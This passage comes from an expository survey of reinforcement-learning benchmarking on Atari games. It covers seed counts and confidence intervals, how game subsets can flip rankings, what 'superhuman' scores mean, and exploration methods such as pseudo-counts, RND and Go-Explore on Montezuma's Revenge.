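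A comparison of SPR with itself, using two separate sets of runs, showed that the two medians could differ by as much as 20% even with 100 runs in each set. When one set's scores were artificially raised by 25%, it took 25 runs to detect the improvement reliably from the medians. A 10% improvement took 100 runs. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed far fewer runs.

Some apparent progress came from differences in scoring rules rather than random seeds. The published results for an algorithm called CURL used the maximum score from several evaluations during training, whereas DER's results came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result.

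Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed results for 55 games with sticky actions at 200 million frames. Researchers generally consider C51 substantially better than DQN, but its confidence interval overlapped heavily with that of a DQN trained with a newer optimiser, Adam. M-IQN was introduced with a claim that its median score was higher than Rainbow's, but those two intervals also overlapped. The published averages alone were therefore weak evidence for the claimed order. An overlap doesn't prove that two algorithms are equally good, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference between their scores instead.

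The ranking of the algorithms also changed with the choice of median, IQM or optimality gap. Plotting the share of runs that exceed each score helps explain why. IQN had more runs than Rainbow above thresholds of 2 and higher, but fewer above lower thresholds. Which is better depends on whether a user cares more about high scores in easy games or acceptable scores in difficult ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Jordan and colleagues concluded that more runs were needed. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 classic test environments, none of them Atari games, about 334,000 times for each algorithm and environment, enough to closely approximate true performance. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies from these runs at each of several sample sizes and checked how often the intervals contained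 the true performance.

Jordan and colleagues concluded that, when all environments counted equally, the intervals could not be trusted with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Even at 100 seeds, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale where most algorithms fall between 0 and 1, so telling all the algorithms apart could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. It takes fewer if one algorithm is far ahead, and including more environments also helps.

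The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because Jordan and colleagues used the mean and required the intervals of all the algorithms to be right at the same time, which is a stricter test. On either estimate, three or five seeds are too few to distinguish algorithms that perform similarly. Most groups can't run 100 seeds. Clark and colleagues' agent can complete 200 million frames within a day on a powerful desktop computer, but at a day per run, 100 seeds on 57 games would take that computer more than 15 years.

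### How the choice of games changes the ranking

The stratified bootstrap resamples the runs within each game but keeps the list of games fixed. A narrow confidence interval is therefore not evidence that the ranking would hold on a different list, and papers do use different lists. For example, the first DQN paper used seven games, and the paper that introduced A3C, a rival algorithm, used five of those seven.

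Castro tested how much the choice of games matters by comparing DQN with Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN. He ran five seeds per game and computed the interquartile mean (IQM) over several subsets of games. The ranking of the two algorithms could change dramatically between subsets, even though the agents and the statistic stayed the same. He recommends reporting results game by game and putting less weight on aggregates.

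Clark and colleagues' results show how easily someone could pick a favourable list of games. Their recurrent agent beats plain BTR by 35.6% across the full suite, but BTR scores higher on Asteroids, Berzerk, Bowling, Breakout and H.E.R.O. On those five games alone, BTR's IQM would be about 2.2, against 1.3 for the recurrent agent. The list doesn't look obviously rigged, since it includes shooters, a sports game and the best-known game in the suite.

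Honest choices can also mislead, and Omi, Bae and colleagues measured how often in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (September 2026). Unlike the rest of this section, their study covers offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded play without acting in the environment, and imitation learning, in which it copies recorded behaviour. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets were for continuous control, such as simulated robots, and half were for problems with discrete actions, mainly Atari.

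They then drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 continuous-control datasets and checked whether the best algorithm on the full set also came first on the subset. With 10 datasets, a different algorithm won on both the IQM and the optimality gap 24.7% of the time. This fell to 15.5% with 20 datasets and to about 10% with 25. An influential earlier paper in the field had used 12 datasets. By searching the random subsets, they could also find, for each of three algorithms, a list of 10 or 12 datasets on which it came first by a clear margin.

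These percentages apply to continuous control, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for agents that learn Atari by playing. But on Atari too, a short list of games can easily favour the wrong algorithm when the algorithms are close overall and each is strong on different games. Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the cases they checked, so extra seeds can't make up for poor tuning.

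### Predicting the full suite from five games

Running the full suite takes a lot of computation, so researchers use subsets. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) noted in *Atari-5* that only one of the 17 algorithms with full results on a public leaderboard came from outside Google and DeepMind. They looked for the five games that would best predict an algorithm's median score on all 57.

Their data were published scores for 62 algorithms. Normalised scores vary by several orders of magnitude, so they first compressed them with a logarithm. They then fitted a weighted sum:

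$$\phi(\text{median}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{5} c_i\, \phi(z_i), \qquad \phi(x) = \log_{10}\big(1 + \max(0, x)\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the normalised score in game $i$, as a percentage, and the weights $c_i$ come from linear regression. The search covered every possible set of five from 56 eligible games, about 3.8 million sets. The set that best predicted the median scores of algorithms left out of the fit was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert.

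| Games used | Share of variation explained (R²) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game only | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 (five more games) | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| The seven games of the first DQN paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |

One well-chosen game predicted the median score better than the seven games used in the first DQN paper. Pong was nearly useless as a predictor, probably because most algorithms reach its maximum score. The hard-exploration games were also nearly useless, because many algorithms score no better than random play on them.

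An error of 10% is too small to change the order of Rainbow, with a median of 227%, and MuZero, a planning agent from DeepMind with 2,041%, but it can reverse the order of agents with similar scores. IQN's median on the full suite was 237%, ahead of Rainbow's, but Aitchison and colleagues predicted 215% for IQN and 225% for Rainbow from their five games.

Two algorithms that differ only in games outside a subset will get the same subset score. Atari-5 also misses differences that the full-suite median misses, because it was designed to predict that median. An algorithm that improved only in the hardest exploration games, for example, might have the same median as before. Atari-5 works well for quickly checking whether a new idea is roughly as good as Rainbow or much better, but poorly for confirming a lead of a few per cent.

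### What "superhuman" means

Papers often describe a normalised score above 1 as superhuman, as *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Whether that description is right depends on who the reference human was. Agarwal and colleagues call the reference player an average human, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* calls the player a professional. According to Castro, the reference is the test gamer DeepMind employed for the 2015 DQN paper. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reference as a human with two hours of play.

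The reference value can also change. The first DQN paper, from 2013, reported a human score of 28,010 on Seaquest, while the list now in common use gives 42,055. An agent that matched the earlier score would have a normalised score of 0.67 on the current list.

Fan argues that "superhuman" performance should be measured against human world records. Agent57, a DeepMind agent from 2020, beat the usual human reference in all 57 games, which its creators considered superhuman. Measured against world records instead, the leading agents left at least 35 of the 57 records unbroken. Agent57's mean score was still 126% of the record level, because a few games in which it far exceeded the record outweighed the many in which it fell short. To limit this effect, earlier researchers had proposed SABER, which caps each record-normalised score at 200%.

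Fan's count dates from 2021, and later agents may have broken more records. Fan helped develop GDI, an agent that ranks higher by world records than by some of the usual measures, so Fan had a stake in the change to world records. World records can also be an unfair standard, because a human record holder may have played for as long as the game allowed, whereas the usual rules stop an agent after 30 minutes.

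*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) sensibly distinguishes human-level play, a score of 1 against an average human, from superhuman play, a score above 1 against the best human. An agent can miss even the weaker standard in individual games. Clark and colleagues' agent is many times better than the human reference at most of the suite, but at Bowling it scores 31, compared with 161 for the human and 23 for random play.

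The comparison also leaves out how long each player practised. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of continuous play. Atari 100k is fairer because it allows two hours of play, roughly the practice time that *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* gives for the human. Even so, the human already knew what a ball, a ladder and an enemy are before starting to practise.

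## What Montezuma's Revenge measures about exploration

An agent explores when it tries actions whose results it can't yet predict. Breakout requires little exploration, because a paddle that moves at random soon hits the ball and scores. Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game about collecting keys and treasure in an underground maze, gives no points until the player completes a long series of jumps and climbs. Researchers have therefore treated a high score as a sign that an agent explores well. But the score also depends on how well the agent learns from rewards it has seen only a few times, how long it trains, and whether it can reload saved positions.

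### The first room and the first level

Joe begins near the top of a room with a key, an enemy and two locked doors. To reach the key, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), he must:

1. climb down a ladder;
2. jump onto a pole, and from there onto a raised platform;
3. climb down a second ladder;
4. walk left and jump to avoid the enemy;
5. climb a third ladder and take the key.

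This takes about 70 agent steps. The key is worth 100 points and opening a door with it another 300, and these are the only two rewards in the first-room experiments of *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The moves before the key earn nothing, so an attempt that fails one jump short of the key scores the same as one that fails on the first ladder, and the agent can't tell from the score that it is getting closer. Researchers call such rewards sparse.

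The first level has 24 rooms, four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to arrive there with two keys. Lintunen and Machado calculate that passing the level takes at least three keys and visits to at least 15 rooms. Each door opened earns 300 points, but an agent that opens every door it finds has no keys left for the last two. Some rooms are dark unless the player has found a torch. The screen shows how many keys the player holds but not which doors are already open in other rooms, so an agent without memory lacks some of the information it needs.

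The game therefore tests more than exploration in the narrow sense of finding the first reward. It also tests whether an agent can learn from that reward, move precisely, and give up a small reward now for a larger one much later.

### Random play and DQN's score of zero

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. It would find the key far less often if only one sequence of 70 actions led there. With 18 actions available at each step, random play would then succeed once in $18^{70}$ attempts, or about $10^{88}$.

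At 300,000 steps per key, and assuming each life lasts about 100 steps, random play reaches the key in about one life out of 3,000. A chain of 70 random choices would succeed at that rate if each choice had an 89% chance of being harmless. Many choices are harmless because several joystick positions do the same thing on a ladder or in mid-air, and Joe can often wait or turn back without losing anything.

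DQN nevertheless scored 0 after 200 million frames, or 50 million agent steps. A purely random player would have found the key more than 150 times in that many steps. Two features of DQN help explain the difference. After the first million frames, it acts randomly only a tenth of the time and otherwise follows value estimates that are useless until it has received a reward. It also learns very little from a rare success. It stores the last million steps and trains on 32 of them, drawn at random, every four steps, so it draws each step about eight times before discarding it. The step that earned the key would account for about eight of the eight million draws made while it was in memory. Q-learning also passes value back one step at a time, so those eight draws would mainly raise the value of the last move before the key.

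Burda and colleagues also argue that an agent that doesn't reliably leave the first room isn't necessarily failing at exploration. They list several agents that averaged about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. Their own baseline averaged 2,497 using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating action values. A stronger learning algorithm or more training can therefore raise a score from 0 to 2,500, and only scores well above that begin to be evidence about exploration.

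### Pseudo-counts

Many methods for hard games use an exploration bonus, which is extra reward that the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent learns from the sum

$$r = r^{\text{game}} + \beta\, r^{\text{bonus}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. The published score still counts only the game's points.

In a small problem, the agent can count its visits to each state and make the bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the count. An agent that follows this rule will provably act almost optimally eventually. The rule fails on Atari because almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so nearly all counts are zero or one.

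Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that similar screens share. Their method uses a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. For each new screen, the software does the following:

1. It records the probability $\rho$ that the model assigns to the screen.
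2. It trains the model on the screen once and records the new, higher probability $\rho'$.
3. It calculates the visit count that would explain the rise, called the pseudo-count.
4. It pays the agent a bonus that shrinks as the pseudo-count grows.

If the screen had a real count of $\hat N$ out of $\hat n$ visits in total, its probability would rise from $\hat N/\hat n$ to $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$. Solving these two equations gives

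$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho} \approx \frac{1}{e^{g}-1}, \qquad g = \ln\rho' - \ln\rho$$

Here $g$ is the prediction gain. A gain of 0.01 means that seeing the screen once more raised the probability the model assigns to it by 1%. The pseudo-count is then near 100 and $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is near 0.1. If the probability doubles, the pseudo-count and $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ are both 1. Bellemare and colleagues added 0.01 to the pseudo-count and set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a completely new screen earned a bonus of 0.5 and a screen with a pseudo-count of 100 earned 0.005. Under the usual reward clipping, the agent earns 1 for picking up the key.

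They first checked the estimate on Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road. A scripted player waited for 250,000 frames, pressed up for 250,000 frames, and then repeated both. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the real count. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken had occupied far more often. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, but an exploration bonus mainly requires them to rank states correctly by how often they have been visited.

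On Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN variant with this bonus learned within 50 million frames to travel consistently through 15 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 by 100 million frames, half of DQN's usual training. The agent had no demonstrations and no access to the emulator's memory, but Bellemare and colleagues also mixed the Q-learning target with the return the agent went on to receive, which carries a reward back to all the earlier steps at once. The mixed target improved results even without the bonus, so the bonus can't account for the whole gain over earlier agents.

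They also added the bonus to A3C, an agent that trains several copies in parallel, and ran it on 60 games. Plain A3C failed to score at least 50% above random play on 15 games, and the version with the bonus failed on 10.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Other researchers based the bonus on surprise. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen after each action, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. Situations the agent sees repeatedly become predictable, so their bonus shrinks. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) added an early version of this bonus to DQN on 14 Atari games, and the agent learned significantly faster than with epsilon-greedy exploration. But after a dramatic change in the game, the model adapted slowly and almost every state earned nearly the same bonus, so the bonus did not guide the agent.

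Predicting every pixel also wastes effort on things that have nothing to do with the agent. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore predicts learned features of the screen instead. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) describes its two networks. The first learns to infer the agent's action from two successive screens, so it needs to keep only the features that the agent's actions influence. The second predicts the next screen's features from the current ones and the action, and the bonus is its squared error.

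Exploration bonuses based on prediction error can fail because of the noisy-TV problem. A television showing random static is never predictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors could watch it forever. Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge with an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen. The agent ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions were on, so the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, and near the boundary the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO with no bonus.

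One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for making errors, since predictions of static never improve. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent with such a bonus began to score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, whereas one using random network distillation needed 50 million. These figures show how early each agent began to score, not how far it eventually got.

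### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues developed at OpenAI, avoids predicting the future at all. It uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second trains on the screens that the agent visits and tries to produce the same numbers as the first:

$$r^{\text{bonus}} = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

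Here $f$ is the fixed network, $\hat f$ the trained one and $s$ the screen. The error is small on familiar screens, where the trained network has learned to imitate the fixed one, and larger on unfamiliar screens. Burda and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten digits. They trained $\hat f$ mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

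RND's prediction target depends only on the current screen, so an unpredictable transition between two familiar rooms no longer earns a lasting bonus. But *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) notes that RND can still treat random observations, such as static that never repeats, as new for a long time.

RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for the human reference. It trained on 1.97 billion frames from 128 parallel copies of the game, equivalent to more than a year of continuous play. It used sticky actions, without demonstrations or saved states. In a longer test with 32 copies, one run visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once, scoring 17,500. Agents trained only on RND's exploration bonus, without the game's points, found more than half of the rooms.

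These results came from several techniques used together. Burda and colleagues let the agent keep earning the bonus past "game over", so that it would not avoid a risky jump just because dying would end the bonus. They also estimated the value of the bonus and of the game's points separately, which brought no gain by itself but let them use a different discount factor for each. Raising the discount factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 improved performance greatly. With the higher factor, a reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value instead of less than 1%.

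The agent's behaviour also showed the limits of a novelty bonus. Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did so because it had little experience of surviving in such places. It also seldom saved its keys, because using one earned points immediately and the bonus for keeping it was too small to compensate. The researchers concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

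DeepMind's Agent57 uses a novelty bonus with two parts. One falls when the agent returns to a place within the same episode, and the other, based on RND, falls over the whole of training. The agent learns a family of policies, ranging from pursuing only the game's points to pursuing novelty strongly, and a separate learner chooses which policy to play. Agent57 used no saved states or demonstrations, but it trained on 100 billion frames, 500 times the usual 200 million. Its successor, MEME, averaged 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge. Training length matters for these agents. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, a reimplementation of Never Give Up, Agent57's predecessor, earned no points in 50 million steps.

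### Saved states and demonstrations

An emulator can save the exact state of a game and restore it later. Go-Explore, the algorithm in *First return, then explore*, uses this ability to search for high-scoring routes before it trains a policy:

1. It divides the game's situations into coarse groups, called cells, and keeps an archive with a saved state for each cell it has reached.
2. It chooses a cell, restores the saved state, and takes exploratory actions from there.
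3. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces an old entry when it finds a better route to the same cell.
4. After the search, it trains a policy to reproduce the best routes under sticky actions.

The last stage uses the backward algorithm, which starts training near the end of a recorded route, where the reward is close. When the agent can finish from there, the starting point moves a little earlier, and this repeats until the agent starts from the beginning of the game.

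Saved states make the search far easier. If a route has seven stretches and random play gets through each with a probability of one in ten, an agent that has to start again after every failure succeeds once in ten million attempts. An agent that saves its position after each stretch needs about ten attempts per stretch, or 70 in all. Most of the difficulty of Montezuma's Revenge comes from having to repeat everything that already works before trying something new, which restoring a saved state makes unnecessary.

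Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points without domain knowledge, more than five times RND's score. Its search ran in a deterministic version of the game, although the final policy faced sticky actions. With domain knowledge it scored far more, 400,000 according to Ali Taïga and colleagues. The version with domain knowledge reads the level, the room, the number of keys and Joe's position directly from the game's memory and uses them to define the cells. *TopoExplore* (2026) reproduces these settings. The search strongly favours a cell if the neighbouring cell with more keys is not yet in the archive, and it makes a cell ten times less likely to be chosen for each level it lies behind the furthest one reached. The designers thus built the value of keys and later levels into the search, whereas the RND agent failed to learn to save keys for later.

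In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan, of Google Research, took the separation of search from learning further with an algorithm called GowU. Simulated players start from the same point and spread out, each holding down one randomly chosen action for a few steps, with occasional random changes. Players that lose a life restart from the position of the survivor with the most points. Ties go to the survivor on the least familiar screen, according to RND. The search used 400 million frames per run, kept sticky actions on, and needed no hand-designed cells. Over 100 runs, the routes it found averaged 98,249 points. The policies trained on those routes averaged 196,312, and the worst of ten training runs scored 130,501.

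GowU's actions are almost as simple as random play, so its success must come from choosing where to restart. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the familiarity measure, the search failed. They used some knowledge of the game by treating a lost life as a failure and blocking a bug that the search had found and could have exploited. Training the final policy took far more frames than the search.

Demonstrations remove even more of the problem, because a human has already found the route. In 2018, several groups used recordings of expert play to match or surpass human experts on Montezuma's Revenge. One of them, Salimans and Chen at OpenAI, combined a single demonstration with saved states. These scores measure how well an agent can learn from a known solution. Burda and colleagues add that none of this work used sticky actions, so the agents could also benefit from the game's determinism.

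The table lists average scores together with the conditions behind them.

| Agent | Average score | Training and aids |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | 200 million frames |
| DreamerV3 | 1,829 | 200 million frames, parallel copies of the game |
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | 1.97 billion frames, sticky actions |
| Wayfarer | 4,187 | 200 million frames, one copy of the game, sticky actions |
| Human reference | 4,753 | |
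| RND | 8,152 | 1.97 billion frames, sticky actions |
| MEME | 9,429 | Exploration bonus, sticky actions |
| Go-Explore, no domain knowledge | 43,791 | Saved states, deterministic search |
| GowU | 196,312 | Saved states, 400 million frames of search and a longer training phase |

Every agent in the table that couldn't restore saved states averaged less than 10,000 points, whereas Go-Explore averaged more than 40,000 and GowU almost 200,000. The final policies of Go-Explore and GowU play the game from the start without restoring anything, so their scores are evidence of skill at Montezuma's Revenge, but not that the algorithms could explore an environment where saving and reloading is impossible. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that arbitrary restores are often impractical on physical systems, but defend the approach because much of modern training happens in simulation.

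### Whether the gains carry over to other games

Published agents for Montezuma's Revenge differ in their learning algorithm, training length and aids as well as in their exploration method. To isolate the exploration method, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tests several bonuses on the same agent, the Dopamine version of Rainbow. Training lasts 200 million frames with sticky actions, with five seeds per game. Following common practice, the paper tunes each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and uses the same settings on the other games. The 2021 paper extends the comparison to 60 games.

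They tested pseudo-counts with two density models, the older CTS and the neural network PixelCNN, along with ICM and RND. They compared these with ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration and with noisy networks, a method from the original Rainbow that adds learned random noise to the network's weights instead of adding a bonus to the reward. The table shows some of the average scores after 200 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues classified the first seven games in 2016 as hard to explore because of sparse rewards. The last three are easy to explore.

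| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | RND | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 2,000 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | -5.3 | -6.5 | -1.8 | -35.9 | -15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
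| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 14,856 | 18,772 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

With each of the four exploration bonuses, the agent scored more than 2,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and with three of them it averaged close to 5,000. The pseudo-count method from 2016 did about as well as RND from 2018. Each method also scored higher at 200 million frames than in its original paper, which Ali Taïga and colleagues attribute mainly to Rainbow being a stronger agent than the older DQN variants. Some of the apparent progress in exploration between 2016 and 2018 therefore came from other parts of the agent or from longer training.

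The advantage disappeared on the other hard games. In the 2019 study, the bonuses only matched epsilon-greedy on five of the six, and epsilon-greedy was clearly better on Gravitar. In the final scores above, no bonus beats epsilon-greedy by more than about 1% on any of the six except Pitfall!, where every agent finished below zero. Researchers originally classified these games as hard because DQN failed at them with epsilon-greedy exploration. Rainbow now earns tens of thousands of points at Private Eye with the same exploration method, so the classification partly reflected DQN's weaknesses as a learner.

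Exploration bonuses often hurt on the easy games. CTS pseudo-counts cut the agent's score by almost half at Space Invaders, and RND cut it by about a quarter at Seaquest. Some helped, though, and pseudo-counts raised the Seaquest score by a large margin. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others. Noisy networks were the only method that clearly improved on epsilon-greedy across the suite, but they were among the weaker methods on Montezuma's Revenge, so scores on that game were a poor guide to choosing an exploration method for Atari as a whole.

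Ali Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' weak results. The first was that tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made them too strong for ordinary games. Retuning CTS and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout raised scores on those five games, but the bonuses still gave little benefit elsewhere, and both still did far better than epsilon-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge. The second explanation was that 200 million frames of training were too few. When they extended training to one billion frames on the hard games and five mostly easy ones, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and on Montezuma's Revenge only RND benefited.

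They suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of an exploration bonus. Its prioritised replay draws surprising experiences from memory more often than ordinary ones. When Rainbow finds a rare reward, it can learn from that reward many times, whereas DQN would draw it only about eight times. Rainbow then has less need for a bonus to bring it back to the same place.

The study's most important limitation is that Ali Taïga and colleagues used only RND's bonus formula. They left out the techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical: bonuses that continue past "game over", separate value estimates, and a discount factor of 0.999 for points (their Rainbow agent used 0.99). They argue, plausibly, that these techniques might help the other bonuses too, but they did not test this. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of bonus formulas inside one agent, but not a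 test of the complete RND agent. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) supports the idea that RND's performance depends on the rest of the agent. In its experiments on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, PPO with RND performed poorly without the entropy bonus, a standard extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied.

Another limit is the number of seeds, since five runs can easily miss a real difference on games where a single discovery determines the score. On Private Eye, epsilon-greedy averaged 128 points after 50 million frames, 12,285 after 100 million and 26,039 after 200 million, so the result depends on when individual runs happened to find the rewards. The claim that bonuses "match" epsilon-greedy on the hard games is therefore less certain than the claim that they did much better on Montezuma's Revenge. The one-billion-frame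 test also used settings tuned for 200 million frames, and Ali Taïga and colleagues expect that retuning would improve the results.

### What newer agents add

Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns skills from its own experience, such as moving right and descending a ladder. Each skill lasts for several steps, and the agent can choose one wherever it could choose a joystick action. One network learns features of the screen that change slowly during play and that the agent can influence. For each feature, the agent trains one skill to raise its value and another to lower it. A slow feature often corresponds to which part of the maze Joe is in, so the skills tend to carry him from one area to another. By combining skills found in the first room, the agent reaches the key in a handful of decisions instead of about 70.

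Over five runs on Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer scored a median of 5,108 points and an average of 4,187, close to the human reference. Rainbow and IQN, the two agents it builds on, had medians of zero. Wayfarer used no saved states, demonstrations or parallel copies of the game. Lintunen and Machado also compared it with a version without skills on the ten hardest Atari games, with 100 million frames and three runs per game. The interquartile mean was 1.44 times as high with skills. This supports the claim that the exploration method itself helped, because the rest of the agent stayed largely the same, although the researchers retuned the noise level for the version without skills.

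The gains were again uneven. Wayfarer beat Rainbow by a wide margin at Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. At Beam Rider, a shooter with plentiful rewards, it averaged 5,077 against Rainbow's 16,930, and at Skiing it scored worse than random play. Experimental settings may explain part of the difference, since the published Rainbow results used the minimal action sets and information about lost lives, but not sticky actions. Still, Ali Taïga and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which an agent can lead on Montezuma's Revenge and fall behind on games where exploration is not the main difficulty.

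Agents with the same name can also score very differently. The Rainbow in Lintunen and Machado's comparison, which used code that DeepMind published, averaged 40 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The Rainbow that Ali Taïga and colleagues ran, also with noisy networks and 200 million frames, averaged 2,435. The two versions differ in their components and game settings, and neither has an exploration bonus. A new method that scored 2,400 points would seem a large improvement over the first version but no improvement over the second. The informative comparison is with the same agent, in the same software, with its exploration method switched off.

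Montezuma's Revenge also has a fixed map, so an agent that has found the way to the key once can use the same route in every later game. Craftax, which Matthews and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies in a world that is newly generated for each episode. The agent can't rely on a saved route and has to learn how to search places it has never seen. *Emergence of Exploration* uses Craftax alongside ten hard Atari games, which lets researchers check whether an exploration method works beyond the one maze on which such methods have often been tuned.

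## How large the search is, and why it is seldom measured

Researchers judge Montezuma's Revenge and several other Atari games to be "hard exploration" games because their rewards are sparse and DQN failed at them, without measuring the search itself. A version of Rainbow that used epsilon-greedy exploration instead of noisy networks later overcame some of those failures, for example at Private Eye. Measuring the search would require knowing how many states a game has, how many steps separate them, and what share of the possible action sequences earns a reward, and nobody knows any of these for most games.

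The theory of difficulty is well developed only for tabular problems, which have so few states that an agent can store a separate estimate for every state and action. For larger problems, Conserva and Rauber (2022) point out in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* that benchmark designers choose environments by experience. One careful example is bsuite, a set of small tasks that Ian Osband and colleagues built around experts' ideas of the main challenges in reinforcement learning. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) note in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* that researchers can't customise bsuite's tasks. This prevents them from enlarging a task or changing what the agent sees to find out what makes it difficult.

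### Distances and gaps

An agent can struggle because some states are hard to reach, or because the best action is hard to identify even after many visits. Conserva and Rauber call the first problem visitation complexity and the second estimation complexity, and theorists have separate measures for each.

The diameter measures how hard it is to move around an environment:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; T^{\pi}_{s \to s'}$$

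Here $T^{\pi}_{s \to s'}$ is the average number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $s$ to state $s'$. For each pair of states, we find the policy with the lowest average, and the diameter is the largest of these averages. A corridor of ten squares has a diameter of 9 if the agent moves one square per step. If each move fails half the time, the diameter is 18. The diameter does not depend on rewards, so it is the same whether the treasure is next to the starting square or at the far end.

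The suboptimality gap measures how much an agent loses by choosing a particular action once and playing perfectly afterwards:

$$\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

The gap $\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$ is the difference between the value of state $s$ and the value of taking action $a$ there, both under the best policy. If the best action is worth 0.60 and another is worth 0.59, the gap is 0.01, and an agent needs many trials to tell them apart. A common measure of difficulty adds up $1/\Delta(s,a)$ over all the suboptimal actions, so a gap of 0.5 adds 2 and a gap of 0.01 adds 100.

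This sum can be misleading. An agent that confuses two actions whose values differ by 0.01 loses almost nothing, so many tiny gaps can make a nearly optimal policy easier to find. The sum also leaves out how hard the states are to reach.

Conserva and Rauber built Colosseum, a software package that computes such measures for small environments. Its benchmark has 80 problems, 20 for each of four learning settings, chosen to differ in diameter and in how much chance affects the value of the next state. In one experiment they raised the probability that an agent in a grid world stays where it is, whatever action it takes. The diameter rose steeply, but the regret of a well-tuned agent, meaning the reward it lost during training compared with the best policy, rose more slowly because the agent's choices mattered less and values were easier to estimate. The diameter therefore exaggerated the increase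 in difficulty.

### The worst case

Imagine a game that works like a combination lock and pays a reward for exactly one sequence of actions. With $A$ actions and an episode of $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ sequences. An agent that tries them in random order has at least an even chance of having found the right one after half of them. Each attempt takes $T$ steps, so the total is

$$T \times \lceil A^T / 2 \rceil$$

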